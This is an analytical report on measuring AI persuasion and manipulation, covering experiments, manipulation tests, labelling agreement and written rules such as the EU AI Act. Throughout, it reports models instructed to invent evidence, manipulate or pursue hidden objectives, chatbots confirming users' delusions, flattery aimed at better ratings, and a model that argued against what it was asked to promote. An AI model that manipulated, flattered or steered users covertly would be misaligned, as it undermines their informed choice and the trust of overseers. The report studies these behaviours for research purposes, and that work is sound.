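Some people reply that ultimate values never legitimately change, and that people who seem to change theirs have only found a better way to pursue what they wanted all along. An AI could then aim at those ultimate values. This reply fits people who change only their plans, like the would-be pianist who mainly wanted a living among pianos. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that preferences also change through drift or by an act of will. The new preferences are then no more informed or rational than the old ones, so an AI can't decide which to serve by looking at what the person has learned.

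### What would you conclude under better conditions?

A designer who can't rely on a person's verdict before or after the change could ask what that person would conclude with more information, more time and a clear head. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes considers a version of this that uses an imagined copy of the person, who has unlimited time and good circumstances in which to think. Under this standard, an AI gives counsel if it moves the real person towards the copy's conclusions, and manipulates her if it pushes her away from them. The devotion of the cult's recruit would be judged by what her well-rested copy would conclude, rather than by her own current view of it.

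In 2024, the philosopher Christian Tarsney proposed a more modest test. Under this test, an AI's statement is deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal conditions", and manipulative if it leads them away from what they would choose under those conditions. Semi-ideal conditions are, roughly, having the relevant information and enough time to think about it. The test can be applied without deciding whether an AI has intentions. Tarsney meant it to support stricter standards for AI than people usually apply to each other, and he suggested tools that would add missing context to what an AI says.

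The test works well for misleading truths. The adviser who showed the woman an accurate record of only one slot machine led her away from the choice she would have made if she had seen the records of both machines. But the chatbot that flattered a man into believing that vaccines are safe passes the test, even though it used flattery, because he would believe the same thing after studying the evidence.

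But someone has to say what the better conditions are. Many philosophers ask for full information, calm reflection and freedom from pressure. Franklin and colleagues argue that these requirements are themselves preferences about preferences, and that some people think their true wishes emerge at emotional moments. A man who proposed in tears at an airport may believe he never knew more clearly what he wanted. An atheist would prescribe a quiet month with books on both sides for the woman who converted during the hymn. A Christian might agree to the month but say that she should spend some of it in prayer, since someone who has never prayed lacks relevant experience. Each could endorse "good conditions for reflection" while defining them in a way that makes her likely to agree with him.

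Reflection may also fail to settle on one answer. Franklin and colleagues note that when people's preferences conflict in an unfamiliar case, they often resolve the conflict in ways that depend on who they are with and how someone presents the issue. Suppose two copies of the convert each have a year to think. One happens to start with Thomas Aquinas and the other with David Hume, and they end up on opposite sides. An AI could then push her either way and claim that it was helping her towards what she would have concluded. The designer could require that every reasonable order of reading lead to the same conclusion, but that might leave very little the AI could safely say about religion.

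Even if there is one answer, the AI has to find it. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to do this, and think neither will work well. An AI could observe what people say and do, and correct for their biases and changes of mind. But Armstrong and the AI researcher Sören Mindermann have proved that nobody can infer both a person's preferences and how rational she is from her behaviour without making assumptions about one of them. The alternative is to put people in ideal conditions and ask them. But the philosopher Roderick Firth, who took this idea seriously, described an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything, which no human can do.

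An AI that uses idealised judgment as its standard must therefore do most of the work of learning human values. If it wrongly believes that everyone would become a utilitarian after enough thought, it will classify its own lectures on utilitarianism as counsel, and the measure meant to protect against badly learned values will contain the same error.

Tarsney's lower standard leaves less to predict, and a company could sometimes test it directly. Suppose a chatbot persuades people to move their pensions. The company could tell a random sample of them the facts the chatbot left out, give them a week to reconsider before the move became final, and count how many changed their minds. Socialists and conservatives could probably agree on the list of facts, most of which would be about fees and risks. A similar test for religious converts would take much longer than a week, and the company would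 have to decide whether the converts should attend church during that time.

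## Where do persuasion experiments and manipulation tests take sides?

Researchers who measure AI's influence on belief mostly use a simpler method than the pension test. They ask people what they think, let them talk to a chatbot, and ask again. Calculating the change doesn't require judging whether the person has become wiser. Researchers make judgments when they decide what to compare the change with, or whether to call it learning or manipulation.

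In most of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, so the changes in belief were not strictly side effects. But a designer could use the same measurements for changes that nobody asked for.

### Counting points of opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about British politics. Across 707 issues, the model argued for a stance that the researchers had chosen in advance. People rated their agreement with that stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is

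effect = average agreement after persuasion − average agreement in a control group

The control group had no persuasive conversation. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 had the largest effect of the standard models, at 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Calculating these figures doesn't require judging any stance, since ten points gained for higher taxes count the same as ten points gained for lower taxes. The researchers also tried to balance the issues. For about half of them, GPT-4o wrote four stances on each sub-topic, two leaning liberal and two leaning conservative. In Carter's terms, this makes the design fairly neutral between British liberals and conservatives, but less neutral if you include anarchists, who may not hold any of the four stances.

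The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims the models made. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim for accuracy from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. 81% of claims scored above 50, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Of eight strategies, telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive, but it reduced the share of accurate claims by the March version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions.

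The models may not have been persuasive because of their false claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. They think a more likely explanation is that models make more mistakes when they include more claims.

Measuring the share of false claims requires fact-checkers whom both sides trust, but not a view on taxes. Hackenburg and colleagues make a value judgment when they call the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy troubling, though it is one that nearly everyone shares. People would disagree more about how to weigh persuasion against accuracy. A campaigner who thinks a policy will save thousands of lives might accept a few false claims in return for ten points of support.

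### Beating the experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human persuaders ranged from randomly chosen members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. A control group chatted to an AI about something non-political.

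Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points and the debaters by 8.3. The AI models moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI still beat the debaters by 4.1 points after they had practised against it and studied what it would have written in their place. It lost its whole advantage when the researchers limited its messages to about the length and speed of the debaters' messages. This limit cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

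The total number of claims a persuader made predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. Asking users whether a chatbot misled them therefore can't replace fact-checking.

In September 2026, the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people who rated their political attitudes again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Persistence is useful to measure, but it doesn't show whether an influence was good, because a pupil's knowledge of how to add fractions and a man's belief that his neighbours are spying on him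 can both last.

One of the experiments measured money instead of opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The number of pence is value-free, but Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the giving as "prosocial", which is a value judgment. Few people would object to that description for a children's charity. If the money had gone to a campaign against abortion, the researchers could have counted the pence the same way, but many readers would have rejected the word "prosocial".

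The researchers say that whether AI persuasion leaves the public better or worse informed depends on what it replaces, since much existing political advocacy is itself selective or misleading. The neutral chat in the control group was a suitable baseline for measuring the size of the effect. But to judge whether the effect is a benefit, someone has to choose another baseline, such as the leaflets and adverts people would otherwise have read, and decide how accurate that material is.

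### Moving belief in both directions

Researchers who ran experiments on conspiracy theories began with the view that reducing belief was the right outcome. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in such theories, and they presented this as a success. Their result did not show whether an AI could increase belief just as easily.

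Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. Only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The table gives the average change in belief in the first three experiments.

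| Model | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence, and the results did not differ significantly between arguing for the theory and arguing against it. The calculation treats the two directions equally. It multiplies the change in belief by +1 for people who heard arguments for the theory and by −1 for people who heard arguments against it, so a positive number always means the AI succeeded.

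Even so, groups with similar average shifts can differ in how many people shift a lot. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The averages were similar because more people in the second group made small shifts. Someone who cares about average opinion would call the two kinds of AI equally powerful, but someone who worries about large shifts would disagree. Both calculations are value-free, but a designer needs a reason to prefer one.

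The choice of outcome matters in the same way. In a fourth experiment, 1,272 people also wrote imaginary social media posts about their theory and rated how likely they were to share them. Arguments against the theory greatly reduced their willingness to share posts supporting it. Arguments for the theory had much less effect on sharing, even when they came from models that had raised private belief by 16 points or more.

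The researchers treated the two groups differently after the conversation. In the first three experiments, they told everyone who had heard arguments *for* a theory that the AI might have deceived them, and gave them a second conversation that corrected its false claims. The second conversation lowered these people's belief in the theory below its starting level. People who had heard arguments *against* a theory got no such correction, although 11.8% of the claims on that side were false in the first experiment. Both groups got the second conversation only in the fourth experiment.

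This difference reflects a judgment that gaining a belief in a conspiracy theory is a harm to repair and losing one is not. That judgment is reasonable here because an automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true. But if about 1,360 people in the first three experiments heard arguments against their theory, the AI would have argued against a true theory with about 27 of them. The theories also included the disputed idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. For a theory like that, correcting both groups equally would be easier to defend.

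Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two thirds. Only 5.9% of its claims for the theories were then clearly false, so counting falsehoods would have missed most of the remaining influence. Costello and colleagues think the model misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Since most of the individual claims were true, calling this misleading relies on the fact-checkers' verdict on the theory as a whole.

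### Looking for manipulation itself

Some developers test for manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's test of its own model, Gemini 3 Pro. The 10,101 participants, from the UK, the US and India, considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements.

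A third of the participants read cards that favoured one option. Another third talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option but was told not to deceive. The last third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative techniques. The researchers recorded whether people's views moved towards the favoured option and whether people then acted on those views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

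The researchers also had another language model check the conversations about policy for eight types of "manipulative cues". The cues include appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal.

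More cues did not reliably mean more influence. In the policy conversations, both versions of the model changed views more than the cards did, but the version told to manipulate changed them no more than the other version did. People who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's side. The cue count and the change in belief therefore measure different things, and Akbulut and colleagues recommend reporting both.

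Each measure rests on its own value judgment. The researchers worked with experts in psychology, sociology, politics and economics to choose the cues they considered the most important threats to people's ability to deliberate. This assumes that such appeals damage deliberation. Most people would agree that false promises do, but an appeal to fear, such as the doctor's photographs of diseased lungs, is harder to judge. Making people doubt their surroundings sounds sinister in a free country, but a dissident under a dictatorship might consider it good advice.

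The researchers use the change in belief as a stand-in for harmful outcomes. They acknowledge that the outcome is harmful only if it goes against the person's own interests, and that their figure also includes people who responded to good arguments. The direction of the change doesn't affect the score. Persuading a reckless investor to choose the safer fund would count towards the model's power to manipulate just as much as persuading a cautious investor to gamble.

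The scoring rule can also affect who counts as persuaded. The researchers recorded a "flip" when someone crossed the midpoint of the scale towards the model's side, so a person who moved from 49 to 51 had flipped, while one who moved from 10 to 49 had not. The average shift used in the political experiments would give the second person's change about twenty times the weight of the first's.

The cards were also one-sided, which further complicates the comparison. In the conversations about supplements, people whose view already fitted the model's goal were less likely to strengthen it after talking to the version without manipulative instructions than after reading the cards. The cards for that topic were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. A low score relative to the cards could therefore mean that the model had little influence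 or that the cards had a lot.

Other tests use no human participants. *CogManip* (2026), for example, tests 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, and uses GPT-4o both to play the human user and to judge whether the model manipulated that user. This makes the test easy to repeat, but it counts only what GPT-4o recognises as manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues also found that their model used manipulative cues more often in simulated conversations than in real ones, so simulated users may exaggerate the problem.

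A measure can also take a side through the goal researchers give the AI. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a model with a hidden objective the researchers considered harmful. Some saw notices during the conversation that named the model's tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of people who saw no notices.

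The researchers count this as protection because they had chosen an objective that people are better off resisting. But everyone in the experiment talked to the manipulative model, so the experiment didn't test whether the notices would also make people ignore good advice. The notices might do so, because one of the tactics they flag is appealing to authority, which a chatbot also does when it tells someone to follow a doctor's instructions. Smith and colleagues themselves warn against encouraging indiscriminate distrust. To test for this, they could give the same notices to people talking to an honest adviser and count a large drop in influence as a failure.

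### Disempowerment in real conversations

These experiments used a chatbot instructed to influence people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined what happens when nobody has given such instructions. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They used Claude itself to classify the conversations so that no person had to read them.

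They consider someone disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they mostly measured the *potential* for this, in three categories:

- **Reality distortion**, for example when the AI confirms that a user is the target of a plot.
- **Value judgment distortion**, when a user hands moral judgments over to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
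- **Action distortion**, when a user lets the AI make personal decisions or write personal messages, and sends them unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. Reality distortion was the most common, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential in at least one category, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

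The researchers also found some evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had done something with the AI's help that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message the AI wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

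A measure based on people's later regret would miss most of the distorted beliefs, because most people who had adopted one still held it. It would catch more of the cases where people sent a message that didn't sound like them, since they often noticed. A measure based on immediate approval would do worse. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on short-term ratings may encourage disempowerment, though they also allow that people may just like to defer.

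The researchers need a standard other than approval to call these conversations disempowering despite the ratings. They use accuracy for beliefs and authenticity for values, by which they explicitly mean that values are personal and each of us has to discover our own. The AI gets the best classification if it offers several perspectives and helps users clarify what they already care about. Someone who thinks that moral truths come from God or from a tradition could reasonably object that this is one view of ethics among several. She might want a chatbot to tell a man plainly that he is treating his wife badly rather than ask him what he values.

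The researchers anticipate part of this objection, saying that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself and that a patient may sensibly defer to a doctor. That is a good reason to measure only the potential for disempowerment. But a conversation scores higher the more the user asks the AI to decide what is right, so the measure still counts moral deference as a risk, which a Catholic who consults a priest might not.

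Religion causes a similar difficulty for the first category. In one group of severe cases, users said they were prophets, shamans or God, and the AI treated this as literally true without suggesting professional help. Some religious traditions have shamans and living prophets, and their members would not accept that a claim to be one is a distortion of reality, though many believers would also worry about a chatbot that told a lonely man he was God. The classification is least controversial for claims that people can check, such as whether a colleague hacked someone's phone.

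Unlike the experiments, this study had no comparison group, so it can't show what users would have believed if they had talked to a friend or to nobody. It measures how often a worrying kind of conversation occurs, but not how much the chatbot changed users' beliefs.

### Treating opposed requests alike

A developer can also aim for neutrality without defining good influence. Developers test models for political even-handedness by making opposed requests, such as for one essay in favour of a policy and one against it, and checking whether the model treats both requests alike. They can do this without taking a view on the policy.

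A test of even-handedness does need a view on which requests form a fair pair. The conspiracy experiments happen to include such a test. Standard GPT-4o tried to persuade people in 97% of conversations when told to promote a theory and in 99% when told to argue against one, which is close to perfectly even-handed. GPT-5.2, which Costello and colleagues tested in their fourth experiment, complied only 21.4% of the time when asked to promote a theory. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points on average. GPT-4o would score better on a test of even-handedness, but Costello and colleagues regard GPT-5.2 as the encouraging example.

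Most people don't think the arguments for and against the moon landing having happened deserve equal time. A developer who agrees will leave the moon landing out of a test for even-handedness and include nuclear power. The test is then neutral on nuclear power, but the developer has already decided which disputes are open and which are settled. People who think the developer was wrong to treat their dispute as settled will not find the test neutral.

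Treating requests alike can also mean either applying the same rule to them or getting the same results. When GPT-4o had to use accurate arguments for both tasks, it argued for the theories in only 85.2% of conversations and against them in 99.5%. If one side of a political dispute has more true statements to draw on, a developer can't give both sides the same rule about accuracy and expect equally persuasive essays. The developer has to choose whether to test for equal rules or equal results.

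Requiring even-handedness also doesn't limit how much a model influences people. A chatbot that moved people 12 points towards whichever side they asked about would pass the test, and so would one that misled both sides equally. But the test can detect a model that helps one party more than another. This matters because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, a company could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if both sides had the same access.

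### Which measurements need a value premise?

A researcher can measure how much a belief changes, how long the change lasts and how evenly a model responds to two given requests. None of this requires deciding whether any of the beliefs is good. Measuring the share of false claims also requires no moral judgment, although it depends on a source of facts that people may dispute. These measurements still involve choices, such as which baseline to use and whether to report the average shift or the share of large shifts, but people on opposing sides could agree on those choices before seeing the results.

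Nobody can count manipulative cues, harmful objectives or inauthentic values without taking sides, because someone has to decide what is manipulative, harmful or inauthentic. The table gives the main premise behind each study or test.

| Study or test | Quantity measured | Value premise |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Shift in opinion, its persistence, share of accurate claims | None for the shift; accuracy matters when they call the trade-off troubling |
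| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Shift in opinion, its persistence, pence donated | None for the figures; giving to the charity is good when they call it prosocial |
| Costello and colleagues | Shift towards or away from a conspiracy theory | Gaining a false belief is a harm to repair |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Share of replies with manipulative cues; changes in belief and behaviour | The chosen cues damage deliberation |
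| *CogManip* | Manipulation of a simulated user | GPT-4o's idea of manipulation is sound |
| Smith and colleagues | Shift towards a hidden objective | The objective is harmful, so resisting it is good |
| Sharma and colleagues | Share of conversations that risk disempowerment | Beliefs should be accurate, and values should be the person's own |
| Even-handedness tests | Difference in the treatment of opposed requests | Both sides of the chosen disputes deserve equal treatment |

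## Do people agree enough about manipulation to build a measure on it?

Every measure of manipulation relies on a value judgment, but this may not matter much if nearly everyone makes the same judgment. Armstrong relied on such agreement in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, and later took a similar view of manipulation. He thought that defining it required some human values, but not all of them.

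Researchers could test how much people agree by showing them the same conversations and asking which ones are manipulative. High agreement would support Armstrong, but only if it held among people who disagree about religion and politics. For example, a Catholic who objects to a chatbot frightening someone into leaving the Church would also have to object to it frightening someone into joining.

### How often do people call the same thing manipulation?

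Computer scientists have collected many such judgments, mostly to train software that detects manipulation. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a trained classifier and stock phrases such as "you are too sensitive" to find dialogues in film scripts that were likely to contain manipulation. Three college students from a group of 17 judged each dialogue.

Two people will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually report a statistic that corrects for this. Wang and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

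κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. In the final set of 4,000 dialogues, all three students gave the same answer on 2,915, so two students who judged the same dialogue agreed about 82% of the time. But the students answered "yes" about 66% of the time, and two people answering "yes" at random that often would agree on 55% of dialogues. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.60.

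Wang and colleagues call this moderate agreement and expected no more because they consider the judgment very subjective. They noticed that some students set a higher threshold for manipulation than others.

Later datasets use other material. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations from the reality show *Survivor*. *CLAIM* (2025) uses courtroom dialogues, which its four researchers labelled themselves. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to this report's question because it uses conversations between a chatbot and a user, which language models wrote. Some of these studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement and can be read in much the same way.

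| Dataset | Material | Labellers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Film dialogues | 17 students, three per dialogue | 0.60 on whether there is manipulation |
| Khanna and colleagues | 220 reality-show dialogues | Five students | 0.43 |
| *CLAIM* | Courtroom dialogues | Four researchers | 0.41 on which techniques the speaker uses |
| Contro and colleagues | Simulated chatbot conversations | Seven screened participants, three per conversation in the agreement test | 0.61 on whether there is manipulation, 0.17 to 0.59 on particular tactics |

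People agree less on how someone manipulates than on whether they do. In the chatbot conversations, agreement was highest for peer pressure and lowest for "negging", which means undermining someone's confidence with criticism or backhanded compliments. The students who labelled *Survivor* found anger and shaming fairly easy to recognise but had trouble with denial and feigned innocence. This may be because anger shows in the words, while recognising feigned innocence requires knowing whether the speaker is innocent.

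How strong the agreement looks also depends on the statistic. If two people each call 90% of conversations manipulative and agree on 90% of them, kappa is only 0.44, because two people guessing at that rate would agree 82% of the time. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.88. About 80% of the chatbot conversations came from instructions to manipulate, so Contro and colleagues report AC1 as well as alpha. Their AC1 is 0.80 for manipulation in general.

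They also accepted only people who got full marks in a screening survey, which included matching each tactic to its definition. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it means the results mostly show that people can apply a definition they have been taught, not that they would have chosen the same one.

Their labellers found manipulation in about 84% of the conversations in which the chatbot was told to manipulate, and in 10% of those in which it was told to be helpful. They also found it in 75% of those in which it was told only to be persuasive. Perhaps language models persuade people by manipulating them, or perhaps the labellers had a broad idea of manipulation. A campaigner or a salesman might have called fewer of these conversations manipulative. The list of techniques that Wang and colleagues gave their students even includes using "logical reasoning" to make someone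 lower their defences.

### Agreement about how much

To set a penalty, a designer also needs a number for how manipulative each conversation is. *CogManip* had 14 trained people rate conversations from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, for a maximum total of 150. Some people's totals ranged from 0 to 120, and even the two people who rated the same conversations used the scale differently. The researchers therefore rescaled each person's scores to have the same average and spread before comparing them with the AI judge's scores.

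After rescaling, the human and AI scores correlated at 0.459, so either set accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The researchers consider this strong evidence that the AI judge is reliable, because the correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be too weak for scoring individual conversations. Rescaling also removes the disagreement between people who see manipulation everywhere and people who hardly ever see it, which a designer has to resolve to set a penalty. The AI judge leans towards seeing it everywhere, since its instructions count a single unnecessary expression of sympathy as manipulation if the chatbot's private reasoning shows that the sympathy had a purpose.

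Better labellers might still disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models mostly classified texts differently from people when people also differed from each other. The models' classifications also varied more from one model to another on those texts. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts or unclear instructions, so replacing human labellers with an AI would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

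### Agreement between opposing sides

A neutral measure needs agreement between groups as well as between individuals. Wang and colleagues compared men and women. Pairs of women gave the same answer 82% of the time, pairs of men 91%, and mixed pairs 83%. Women agreed with men about as often as with each other, although only three of the students were men. A designer who wants to be neutral between believers and atheists would need the same comparison for religion.

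A single kappa for everyone can hide a complete split on the subjects that matter most. Suppose a Christian and an atheist each label 100 conversations:

- In 40, a chatbot makes threats or invents evidence, and both people call it manipulative.
- Another 40 are about train times, and both call them harmless.
- In ten, the chatbot leads someone towards Christianity, and only the atheist calls it manipulative.
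- In the last ten, it leads someone away from Christianity, and only the Christian does.

The two people agree on 80 of the 100 conversations. Each answers "yes" 50 times, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This is about the same as for the film dialogues, even though the two people disagree about every conversation on religion.

In 2017, David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Todd Rogers reported that Americans found government "nudges", such as enrolling people in a pension by default, more acceptable when they were illustrated with policies or politicians those people supported. Without political cues, people on the left and right had similar views of nudges. So people may be able to agree on which methods an AI can use if they decide before they know whom the rule will help. Once they know, they may find it hard to apply the rule consistently.

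### What do written rules have in common?

Rules that many people have accepted are another kind of evidence. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, bans some manipulative AI. The ban applies if the AI uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, that distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm to somebody. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) examines the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which has nearly the same conditions.

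All of these conditions must hold, so the ban covers much less than most people's idea of manipulation. If a chatbot uses a dishonest trick to convert a woman to another religion, and she lives happily afterwards, the ban probably doesn't apply. The harm requirement lets a Catholic and an atheist both support the law without agreeing about conversion, but they can't use the law to judge most conversions.

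Franklin and colleagues criticised Parliament's version for leaving its main terms unclear. In the narrow meaning they describe for "subliminal", the person never notices the stimulus, as with the flashed "Drink Coke" advert. In the broad meaning, the person is likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. They prefer the broad meaning because it covers more of the ways an AI could harm people. But few people know how a chatbot's friendly tone affects them, so the broad meaning could cover almost any conversation. A regulator who used it would have to check whether the technique significantly reduced the person's ability to act on their own values. That brings back the problem of whether to use the values they had before the influence or after it.

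They also object that the Act protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. An AI could change what someone wants without immediately changing what they do, and the harm might come much later. They would extend the ban to systems that purposefully distort preferences. This would cover more of the manipulation that works slowly, but regulators would have to decide which changes in preference are distortions. A religious convert's old and new congregations, for example, would probably disagree about whether the conversion was a distortion.

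In February 2025 the European Commission published non-binding guidelines to clarify the ban. They describe manipulative techniques as those intended to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy and free choice, and distinguish them from lawful persuasion, whose aims are open. They also list factors for judging whether harm is significant, such as how severe it is, how long it lasts and how vulnerable the affected people are. These factors should help a regulator assess a financial loss, but the definition of manipulation is less helpful, because people who disagree about what is manipulative will often disagree about what undermines autonomy.

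AI companies have written their own rules. Anthropic says in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses, and should suspect that something is wrong if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. On contested political and moral questions, it should give balanced information and generally keep its opinions to itself, but where the evidence is clear it should say so plainly.

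The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbid the company's models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. The forms of steering they list include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial topics. But a parent who wants a chatbot to leave religion to the family might consider such a refusal neutral.

The table separates the parts of each rule that are mostly factual from the parts that need a value judgment.

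| Rule | Mostly factual | Needs a value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Whether the person noticed the technique; whether they would otherwise have decided differently | Whether the technique was manipulative; how much impairment is "appreciable"; what counts as significant harm |
| Anthropic's constitution | Whether Claude gave evidence; whether that evidence was accurate | Which emotional appeals are relevant; what counts as a weakness; which questions are open |
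| OpenAI's *Model Spec* | Which facts and viewpoints the model left out; whether it refused to discuss a topic | Which omitted facts were relevant; what counts as psychological manipulation |

All three rules are against deception and against influence that gets around people's ability to decide for themselves. This is some evidence of common ground, but the rules come from a European legislature and two companies in San Francisco, which are a narrow sample of people. People can also accept the same wording and mean different things by it. For example, both sides of the abortion debate might accept a rule against hiding "relevant" facts but disagree about which facts are relevant.

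### Which parts of manipulation need a value judgment?

Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation by AI depend on four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI has an **incentive** to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. A designer can check for one by tracing how the AI's decisions affect its reward. The news app, for example, gained clicks by making readers angrier. The check doesn't require deciding which beliefs are good, but the designer still has to choose what to include in it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that a person's beliefs and preferences may be hard to separate.

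**Intent** matters because an AI may never learn to act on its incentives. One way to look for intent is to change the effects of the AI's actions and see whether its behavior changes too. If a chatbot stops flattering users once flattery no longer improves its ratings, it was probably flattering them to improve its ratings. Whether an AI has intent is also a factual question, though researchers have not agreed on how much evidence of planning is enough to establish it.

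**Covertness** is the degree to which someone is unaware of how an AI is trying to change them. Somebody has to decide what the person needs to know, which could be that an AI is involved, how it makes decisions, or how the company trained it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that if a person knows about the influence and "meaningfully" assents to it, it is persuasion, not manipulation. Whether assent is meaningful is partly a value judgment, particularly if the person is a child or recently widowed.

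**Harm** depends most on values. Judging it requires a baseline and a view of what makes someone better off. Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect any attempt to separate harmful from harmless changes in belief to be politically fraught. They also point out that a designer can hide such a judgment in the baseline. If people's views would have moved left without the AI, a measure that uses that shift as its baseline will favour the left.

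A measure that leaves out harm and relies on the other three criteria can't always distinguish manipulation from teaching. For example, a program that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises might be rewarded when she learns, which gives it an incentive to change her beliefs. It may also plan its choices in order to do so, and she doesn't know why she gets one exercise and not another. By these three criteria, it is as manipulative as a video feed that gradually gets her addicted. Carroll and colleagues use a program of this kind to argue against treating all intentional influence as manipulation, since a maths program that didn't change pupils' beliefs would be useless. The program differs from the feed in harm, which takes a value judgment to assess. That judgment causes little trouble here, because hardly anyone thinks that learning maths is bad for children.

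### Secular schools

Other lessons are more controversial. Some religious groups, for example, regard secular schooling as indoctrination. Armstrong concludes from this example that people have to use some of their values to tell education from indoctrination.

Parents in such a group could use the four criteria to support their view. The school has a reason to change what children believe, since it succeeds when they learn what it teaches, and it plans its lessons to achieve this. The children don't notice how ten years of lessons that never mention God affect their picture of the world. And the parents think losing faith is the worst thing that could happen to a child. Secular parents could make the same argument against a religious school, with the loss of independent thought as the harm. Both groups might describe the schools accurately and still disagree about which one is indoctrinating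 its pupils.

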